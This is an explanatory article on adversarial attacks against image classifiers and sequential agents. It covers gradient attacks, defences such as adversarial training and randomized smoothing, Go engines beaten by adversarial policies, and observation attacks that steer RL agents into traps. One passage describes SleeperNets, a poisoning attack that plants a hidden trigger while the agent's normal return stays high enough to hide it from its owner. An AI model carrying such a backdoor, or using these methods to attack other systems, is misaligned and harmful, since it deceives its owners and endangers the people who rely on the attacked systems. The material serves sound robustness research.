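# Adversarial attacks on sequential decision-making agents, from image classifiers to Go engines

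## What is an adversarial attack on an agent that acts over many steps?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a trained machine-learning system fails, even though it does well on ordinary ones. Early research focused on classifiers, which take one input and return one label. According to a taxonomy of attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers showed in 2004 that altered messages could get past simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to mislead neural networks. Unlike a classifier, an agent acts repeatedly. A Go program plays a hundred or more moves in a game, a robot controller sends motor commands many times a second, and a language model working as an agent may issue hundreds of commands before its task ends.

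### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed or chosen so that a trained model gets it wrong. With images, the change is usually a perturbation, a small amount added to or subtracted from each pixel. Its size must be limited, because replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat would also change a classifier's answer. The usual limit, epsilon (ε), is the most that any pixel may change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, relate this limit to the precision of the data. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range from dark to light. A change smaller than that should not affect a classifier's answer.

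A linear model shows why small changes to the input can make a large difference. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results into a score. Suppose it has 3,000 inputs, about as many as a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and weights that average 0.1 in absolute size. An attacker who may shift each input by 0.01 can raise the score most by increasing every input that has a positive weight and decreasing every input that has a negative one. Each shift adds 0.001 to the score on average, so all 3,000 add 3. If the model classifies images as "cat" above zero and "dog" below, the attack makes it misclassify every dog image that originally scored between −3 and 0.

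In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. The change in score therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because the shifts mostly cancel. If every weight had magnitude 0.1 and each shift had a random direction, the score would typically move by about 0.055 (0.001 times the square root of 3,000). The attack would move it by 3, more than fifty times as much.

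Neural networks are not linear, but an attacker can treat one as if it were, close to a given input. The tool for this is the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the network's error. The one-step attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues call the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss that training tries to reduce. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase J. This takes little computation, because a single backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.25, the attack made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change that large is plainly visible,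 but people can still read the digits easily. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified a photograph.

The linear explanation is probably incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along the attack's direction than along a random one. So the sum above is only a guide for a deep network, though it is exact for a linear model and the attack works on both.

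### States, actions and policies

Work on agents uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In Go, the state includes the stones on the board, whose turn it is and any history the rules take into account. The observation is what the agent receives, which may be only part of the state or a noisy version of it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a maze where an agent sees only what is in front of it, so an agent that sees a door could be in many different places.

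An action is whatever the agent can do at one step, and a policy is the rule that picks the next action from what the agent has observed. In the systems covered here, the policy is usually a neural network. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward and moves to a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, often with later rewards counted for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. A Go program gets a reward of 1 for winning the game, −1 for losing, and 0 for every move before the end.

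A Markov decision process combines these pieces into one mathematical object. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a rule for rewards, and a discount on later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the agent sees only part of the state, the process is called partially observable. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

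### How an AlphaZero-style engine chooses a move

Programs for board games have long combined search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with evaluation, which gives a position a number for how good it is (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, used neural networks for part of this work. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced its successor, AlphaZero, which started from random play and the rules alone. KataGo, an open-source Go engine by David Wu, follows the same design and is the program attacked in much of the research on Go.

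The engine has one network with two main outputs. The policy head gives every legal move a probability, roughly how promising the move looks at first sight. The value head estimates how the game will end from the present position. Neither looks ahead. That is the job of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the present position, walks down the tree and adds a new position at the bottom, which the network then evaluates. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for the walk. At each position it goes to the move c with the highest value of

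V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average evaluation found so far below that move, P(c) the probability from the policy head, N(c) the number of earlier passes through the move and N the total over all moves from that position. Say the search has made 100 passes. Move A has had 80 of them, with an average value of 0.55 and a policy probability of 0.5, so it scores about 0.62. Move B has had 5, with a value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.1, and it scores about 0.68. The next pass goes to B. The formula favours moves that have turned out well, but it keeps sending some attention to moves that the search has neglected, in proportion to how plausible the policy head rates them.

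When the search ends, the engine picks its move according to how often the passes went through each candidate. The number of positions examined, called visits, is the usual measure of how much the engine searches before a move. AlphaZero used 800 visits in training; KataGo used 600, and later 1,000, on the turns that got a full search. With a single visit, the engine does not look ahead and plays straight from the policy head.

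The engine generates its training data through self-play, playing both sides of a game with search choosing the moves. Training then pulls the value head towards the game's actual result and the policy head towards the distribution of moves that the search preferred. Search usually plays better than the bare network, so the network improves by imitating it, and the next round of search starts from a better network. KataGo's main run in Wu's paper took 19 days and 4.2 million games. Random noise in the search adds some variety, but the engine plays only against itself, so the network gets little training on positions that rarely arise in self-play.

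### What many steps change

An accuracy of 99% may be good enough for a classifier but can leave an agent close to useless, because errors can compound over many steps. If an agent makes 250 moves in a game, with an independent 1% chance of a fatal error on each move, its chance of finishing without one is 0.99 to the power of 250, or about 8%. To finish 90% of games without a fatal error, it would need an error rate of about 0.04%, or roughly one move in 2,400.

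That calculation overstates the risk in most real tasks, because an agent can often recover from its errors. A robot that stumbles may regain its balance, and a Go player who loses a few stones may win others elsewhere. If the agent recovers from nine in ten errors that would otherwise be fatal, the fatal error rate drops to 0.1% a move and the chance of getting through 250 moves rises to about 78%. A classifier has no chance to correct an image it has already mislabelled. Whether sequential agents are more or less fragile than classifiers therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the answer can differ between tasks.

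Both calculations fail when there is an attacker, because the errors and their timing are no longer random. The attacker can, for example, wait through two hundred harmless moves and strike when the agent can no longer recover. ε only limits how much each observation may change, so a full description of the attack must also specify how many observations the attacker may change, and when. Some attacks coordinate their changes over several steps, which makes them harder to detect.

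An agent's own actions also matter because they usually change the state of its environment and so determine what it encounters later, whereas a classifier's answer about one image doesn't affect which image comes next. One poor move can put the agent in a situation its training hardly covered, where another poor move is more likely. An attacker may therefore succeed without falsifying anything, by leading the victim (researchers' term for the agent under attack) into a situation where it makes mistakes on its own.

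### Where an attacker can act

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. The observation attack is the most similar to an attack on images, because it changes what the victim sees without changing the real situation. For example, an attacker might perturb a frame from a car's camera, so that the policy steers by the altered frame while the road stays the same. The one-step gradient attack can be used here with almost no change in notation. In *RoAd-RL*, a software library for testing such attacks, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) write it with the observation in place of the image and the policy's loss in place of the classifier's. NIST also describes a physical version, in which black and white stickers made a classifier misread road signs.

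An attacker could also tamper with actions after the policy has chosen them and before they take effect. For example, the motor might receive "accelerate" when the policy outputs "brake". This power is often so strong that we learn little about the policy from a successful attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an attacker who can force the opponent's moves in Go could make it resign.

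An attacker who acts as an opponent needs much less access, because it doesn't have to change any pixels or commands. In a game or in traffic, other parties act in the same environment as the victim, and one of them may be hostile. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player, and it still beat KataGo at superhuman settings. Researchers use the term "adversarial policy" for an opponent trained to make one particular victim fail.

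An attacker can tamper with an agent's rewards and training data before the agent is finished. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data, often to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that the attacker can present later. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) describes an attack by an intruder on the machine where the agent trains. After an episode, the intruder adds a trigger pattern to a small fraction of the recorded observations and rewrites the rewards, so that one chosen action earns the most reward wherever the trigger appears and the value of ordinary play stays the same. In six environments, including simulated driving, bitcoin trading and two Atari games, the trigger then produced the chosen action 100% of the time. The agents kept at least 96.5% of the return of unpoisoned ones, so their owner would have noticed little wrong,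 and the attack could succeed with less than 0.05% of the training data poisoned. The attacks discussed from here on target finished agents whose training the attacker did not touch.

### Worst cases and access

A system's average-case performance is how well it does on inputs or opponents as they ordinarily come. Its worst-case performance is how well it does on the most damaging ones within some allowed set, such as all images within ε of a real one, or all opponents who obey the rules. The two can lie very far apart. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of ordinary images and on 99% of attacked ones. For an agent the comparison is between its usual return and its return against the worst attacker allowed. (In games a related quantity, exploitability, measures how much a best possible opponent could gain.)

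Average and worst-case performance also require different evidence. A few thousand ordinary games give a good estimate of an average win rate, but no number of them can establish the worst case. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, while a failed one may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. Wang and colleagues observe that we know without an experiment that Go agents have weaknesses, because perfect play is out of reach in a game with around 10¹⁷² possible states. It was uncertain how hard those weaknesses would be to find.

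The form of an attack depends partly on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights. The one-step gradient attack is normally white-box, since computing the gradient requires the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally and relies on its responses to queries. Even so, according to NIST, recent methods can mislead a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target.

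Gray-box access falls between white-box and black-box access, but definitions vary. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights, and it classifies query access alone as black-box. Wang and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who can run the victim's network on any input but can't read its weights, which is the meaning used below. Anyone who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source Go program has at least this much access. Wang and colleagues also assume that the victim's policy stays fixed, as it does when a company deploys a trained network and doesn't update it. The attacker can then practise against the same opponent for as long as the computing budget lasts.

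## Which defences have held up for image classifiers?

Adversarial training has held up better on images than any other defence without a mathematical guarantee. The network's owner attacks it before release, as an outsider would, and trains it on the images that fool it. Most other early defences failed once someone attacked them thoroughly, and researchers now test defences differently as a result.

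Szegedy and colleagues were the first to identify adversarial examples in image classifiers, according to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014), they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The resulting images often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different pictures. Szegedy and colleagues also tried adding such images to the training data, but each one took a slow numerical search to find. Goodfellow and colleagues developed a one-step attack that was fast enough to run throughout training. Training with it cut the error on attacked images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but networks trained this way often remained vulnerable to attacks that took several smaller steps.

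### Training against the worst perturbation

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

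Here f is the network with weights θ, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss, and E the average over images. S is the set of perturbations δ the attacker may use. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, S usually contains every δ that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255.

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that causes the highest loss while the weights are fixed. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. Ordinary training is the special case where δ is always zero.

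Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack in small steps:

δₜ = clip( δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ L(f(x + δₜ₋₁; θ), y)) )

Bartoldson and colleagues use ten such steps with α = 2/255. For each image in a batch, the program starts from a random perturbation inside S. At each step, it computes the gradient, moves every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any change larger than 8/255 back to that limit. For example, suppose a pixel value starts 5/255 above its original and raising it keeps increasing the loss. The first step takes it to 7/255 above the original, and the second would take it to 9/255, so the program clips it to 8/255. Ten steps can carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so the random start doesn't restrict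 where it can finish.

The program updates the weights only once, after the tenth step, to lower the loss on the attacked images. This changes the network slightly, so the next batch needs a fresh attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration of this training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

A ten-step attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the case for adversarial training is empirical. It rests on how little stronger attacks have reduced the accuracy of trained networks. Madry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network under their strongest attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences against a common set of attacks, lists the network at 44.04%. Later versions of adversarial training have sometimes lost more. One from 2020 fell from a reported 58% to 53.42%, though it still kept most of its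 reported accuracy.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences looked better than adversarial training and took less computation. A typical one might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. The network's output then changes in jumps as the input changes and is flat between them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack fails because it has no direction to move in. This is called gradient masking, and it hides the misclassified images from one method of search without removing them or moving them farther from the original image.

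Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Against defences that used rounding or similar operations, they ran the real operation forwards but computed the gradient as if the operation had returned its input unchanged. This gave an approximate gradient that was accurate enough to guide the attack. Against defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, also among the nine, did not depend on gradient masking.

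An attacker can also succeed without using gradients. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the network's output change abruptly as the input changes. Its RobustBench entry lists 18.50% accuracy under the standard attacks and 7.40% under an evaluation that included thirty restarts of Square Attack, which only queries the network. An attack designed for the defence reduced a related model's accuracy to 0.16%.

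Masking can also creep in when somebody adds a component to a network that is already robust. MeanSparse, from 2024, suppresses small variations in a network's internal activations. A 2021 defence adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The leaderboard has the accuracy of the original networks, the first score with the addition, and the score after a better-aimed attack:

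| Addition | Original network | With addition, standard attacks | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Differential-equation block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three ended up with lower scores than the network they were supposed to improve. The better attack on MeanSparse used the substitute gradient described above. Transferring an attack prepared on the original network was enough for the differential-equation block. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still ranks MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10 with its superseded score of 75.28%.

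### The rule of evaluation

These failures led to the rule that a defence's score only counts if it was tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed by an attacker who knew the defence. The rule is hard to follow. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive attacks. Researchers have little reason to keep looking for weaknesses once their own defence appears to work, so evaluations by outsiders carry more weight.

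Some simple checks can reveal gradient masking. Accuracy should fall to zero as the permitted perturbation grows, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. If an attacker who can only query the network does better than one who has its weights, the gradient is probably misleading.

Adaptive attacks take a lot of skilled labour, and no two are alike, which makes defences hard to compare. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore start with AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks, and count an image as safe only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. They accept only networks that have generally nonzero gradients, produce output without randomness, and run no optimization loop while classifying. They argue that defences that break these conditions often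 make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, except for defences with provable guarantees. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard ranks each defence by its lowest accuracy under any attack so far.

The choice of attack affects the measured accuracy of even a sound defence. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 50 images, an adversarially trained network kept 58% accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack, but only 52% under two of AutoAttack's four components. The six-point difference amounts to only three images, but papers have announced new records on smaller margins.

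### What randomized smoothing guarantees

A certificate guarantees that no attack within a stated limit can change a classifier's prediction. The best-known way to get one for a large image classifier is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee for the method, which researchers have since adapted to agents.

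The method makes many copies of an image, adds independent random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network answers "cat" on a share p of all possible noisy copies. An attacker who moves the image by a distance R moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by R, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the share of "cat" answers can't change arbitrarily fast. The defender's worst case is a flat boundary between "cat" and everything else, at right angles to the move. The share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. "Cat" keeps its majority until that share reaches one half, so the answer is safe for every move shorter than

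R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If the runner-up's share is known to be at most q, the radius becomes σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is larger when the remaining answers are split among several classes.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is 0.64. R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each by about 3/255. To cover a change of 8/255 in every value, R would have to be 1.74, which at the same σ requires "cat" to win more than 99.97% of the noisy copies. Adding more noise raises σ but also makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers p.

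In practice, the program estimates p from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Their ImageNet classifier, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was certifiably correct on 49% of test images for any change shorter than 0.5. More training data seems to help. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), the estimated performance of randomized smoothing scaled very well with the amount of data.

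Other certificates avoid sampling by calculating bounds on what each layer can output. These certificates can be tight, but the networks that allow this have low accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies only 44.73% of unaltered test images correctly. It is proven to classify 32.24% correctly under any perturbation up to 8/255, close to the 32.64% it gets right under the best known attack.

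A certificate guarantees that the network's answer won't change within the radius. The answer may still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only images that the network also classifies correctly. The certificate doesn't cover changes outside the radius, even those that look harmless to a person. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the range moves it a distance of 5.5, more than eight times the radius in the example. A small rotation or a shift of a few pixels can move it just as far.

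Adversarial training also doesn't reliably protect against perturbations the network wasn't trained on. Croce and colleagues tested one ordinary and three adversarially trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, and the adversarially trained networks between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

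### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 93.68% of ordinary images and 73.71% of attacked ones. A vision transformer from Wu, Song and colleagues' *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does slightly better but is not on the leaderboard. ImageNet is harder, even though attacks on it are usually limited to 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. The best listed ImageNet network, from a method called MIMIR, correctly classifies 78.62% of ordinary images and 59.68% of attacked ones.

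| Network | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, limit 8/255** | | |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| **ImageNet, limit 4/255** | | |
| Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
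| MIMIR, 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The scores from 2018 and 2019 are out of date, and the leaderboard is getting old too. In July 2026, Bunzel found no model on it newer than 2024. Making a network robust also usually reduces its accuracy on unaltered images somewhat. The table understates this loss because the newer networks are larger than the ordinary ones listed beside them.

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from more data. On the leaderboard, the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, scores 57.14% with the original 50,000 training images, 65.87% with additional real images, and 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images from a generative model, though the training methods also differ somewhat. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images for their best network.

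They also asked how far this could go. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a curve to the results:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E stays fixed and corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% accuracy under attack. People also score about 90%, by the same paper's estimate, but training a network to reach that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time. The paper's best network used a little over 10²¹ operations, so I would not rely on the exact ceiling, because the forecast extends the curve across nearly nine orders of magnitude.

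The human figure comes from a small study in which three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong under attack. By the paper's criteria, 727 of these no longer fitted their original label, because the attack had either blurred the object beyond recognition or produced a convincing picture of something else, such as a horse that most of the labellers took for another animal. Excluding those 727 images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three people from one team are weak evidence of the best accuracy humans can reach, but the images show that a limit of 8/255 sometimes lets an attacker change what is in the picture. The limit also excludes some changes that leave the content intact, such as brightening the picture of a cat.

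Scale has brought larger gains on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on about a billion web images and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on small images with one-step attacks, then finished with a short phase at full resolution with three-step attacks. The network had trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. When the limit applied to the total change instead, measured in two ways, it still beat earlier networks trained against the per-pixel limit by about 13 and 14 points. ImageNet networks had been smaller relative to the difficulty of the task, which may be why they had more to gain.

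### Does a vision transformer help?

Most of the older networks in these comparisons are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and combine what the filters detect. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison by Bai and colleagues as showing that transformers are not inherently more robust than convolutional networks when both are trained the same way. Early reports that the transformer design improved robustness often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks, according to *In Transformer We Trust* (2026).

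The ImageNet results that Croce and colleagues list also show only small differences between transformers and convolutional networks. In one 2023 paper, a large transformer, Swin-L, reached 59.56%, compared with 58.48% for the convolutional ConvNeXt-L. In another paper from that year, a mid-sized ConvNeXt did better than a transformer of similar size, with 56.14% against 54.66%. These differences of a point or so are much smaller than the effect of adversarial training itself.

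On CIFAR-10, Wu, Song and colleagues' transformer scored 71.31%, against 70.69% for the WideResNet, with a third as many weights and a similar length of training. Most of their lead over older networks came later, from a larger transformer and five times as many passes through the data. The transformer was also harder to train. With the usual WideResNet optimizer, it reached only 75.06% on ordinary images, against 94.35% with a newer one. It also needed synthetic data. Trained on the original images alone, it kept 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 73.77% when nine in ten training images were synthetic.

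## What can an attacker do by altering what the agent sees?

Small changes to what an agent observes can make it lose every point of a video game in which it would otherwise win every point. Gradient attacks developed for image classifiers cause much of this damage. Attackers do the most damage when they plan over a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish) instead of attacking each observation separately.

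### From photographs to game screens

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried the one-step gradient attack on agents that play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each agent received the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1. They trained the agents with three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. DQN learns a Q-value, an estimate of the return from taking an action, for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. TRPO and A3C train a network that gives each action a probability.

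When the input is a photograph, the attack pushes the network away from the correct label. A game screen has no label, so Huang and colleagues instead used the action the policy already preferred, assuming that a well-trained policy is usually right. DQN jumps abruptly from one action to another, which masks the gradient, so they converted its Q-values into probabilities when they computed the attack.

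In many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. This is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, so rounding the attacked image to 8 bits would restore the original. An attacker therefore could not make such a change by tampering with the screen, and would have to alter the numbers inside the computer just before they reach the policy. Agents trained with all three algorithms were vulnerable, and those trained with DQN were generally the worst affected. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. The attack could then put all of the permitted change into a few pixels, which did the most damage for the same ε. In one Pong frame it added a fake ball below the real one.

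The attack also worked without access to the victim's weights. Perturbations computed on a second network, trained with the same algorithm from a different random start, still lowered the victim's score. Perturbations from a network trained with a different algorithm lowered it less, but the drop was still significant in most games, especially at larger ε.

### When to strike and where to lead the agent

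Huang and colleagues attacked every frame, which is wasteful and easier to detect. In Pong, it makes no difference what the agent does while the ball is far from its paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for the moments that matter by measuring how strongly the policy prefers its best action to its worst:

c(s) = max over a of π(s, a) − min over a of π(s, a)

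Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. If every action looks about equally good, c is near 0 and the attacker does nothing. If c exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker computes a perturbation that makes the agent take its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of about 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

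Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the agent to a state chosen by the attacker, which they called the enchanting attack. They first trained a network to predict future screens from the current screen and a sequence of actions. At each step, the attack samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the target, samples again around those, and repeats this several times. It then perturbs the current screen so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. After the agent moves, the attack plans again from the new state, in case the agent took a different action.

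For targets less than 40 steps away, the agent ended up close to the target more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The researchers used states reached by random sequences of actions as targets and measured closeness by comparing images. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can steer an agent over a few dozen steps, but not that the attacker can steer it into any particular disaster.

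### The attacker's own decision problem

Lin and colleagues used a rule of thumb to decide when to attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an attacker to the Markov decision process in order to define the strongest possible attack. In this state-adversarial Markov decision process, each true state s has a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show in its place, such as all images within ε of the real one. The attacker picks an observation ŝ from B(s), and the policy chooses its action based on ŝ. The attacker does not change s itself, so the next state depends on s and the chosen action.

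For a fixed policy π, the return under the strongest attack satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

where p gives the probability of each next state s′, R is the reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. The false observation ŝ appears only inside the policy, while the true state s determines what happens next. With few enough states, a program can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

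This is the standard equation for an agent's best policy, except that the attacker minimises where the agent would maximise and chooses observations instead of actions. Finding the strongest attack is therefore a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's state is the true state, its action is the observation it shows, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. The attacker can treat the victim as part of its environment because the victim's policy is fixed. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) tests its defence by freezing the defended agent and training a DQN to attack it.

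An attacker who considers only the current step can miss the most damaging plan. Suppose a delivery robot drives along a path beside a canal. It has three possible states: on the path, on the bank, and in the canal, which ends the episode. The attacker can show the robot one of two altered views when it is on the path, and only one when it is on the bank.

| True state | View shown | Robot's action | Reward | Next state |
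|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Real view | Drives on | 1 | Path |
| Path | View X | Brakes (90%) | 0 | Path |
| | | or drives on (10%) | 1 | Path |
| Path | View Y | Veers (50%) | 1 | Bank |
| | | or drives on (50%) | 1 | Path |
| Bank | Real view | Steers back | 1 | Path |
| Bank | Altered view | Veers again | −10 | Canal |

With a discount of 0.9 per step and no attack, the robot's return is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. View X changes its action nine times in ten and view Y only five times in ten, so an attacker trying to maximize the chance of changing the current action always shows X. The robot's average reward then falls to 0.1 per step and its return to 1. View Y does not reduce the reward immediately, but half the time it puts the robot on the bank, where the second altered view sends it into the canal. The return under this plan satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5V − 0.5 × 10), which gives about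 −6.4.

The robot's own Q-values would not help the attacker find this plan, because they estimate the robot's return if nobody interferes later. On the path, veering has a Q-value of 10, the same as driving on, because an undisturbed robot would steer back from the bank. Braking has a Q-value of 9, so an attack that aims for the action with the lowest Q-value also picks X.

Neither the canal example nor the problem in general depends on a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave an agent on a small grid an optimal policy stored as a simple table. An attacker who could only change the agent's reported position to a neighbouring square repeatedly made it walk into a trap. In a three-state example from the 2020 paper, the best ordinary policy gets no reward under attack, while an agent that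 ignores its observations and acts at random still gets some.

### Attacks that learn

Real tasks have too many states to solve the equation exactly, so in 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained a second neural network as the attacker, a method that became known as SA-RL. At each step, the attacking network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, and a program clips it to the allowed limit. The attacker needs to run the victim but doesn't need its weights or gradients.

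The researchers tested SA-RL on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the robots earn reward mainly by moving forward. A four-legged robot called Ant normally scored 5,687. MAD, an attack that maximises the change in the robot's action at each step, reduced this to 1,759. With the same limit on changes to each observation, SA-RL made the robot move backwards and score −872.

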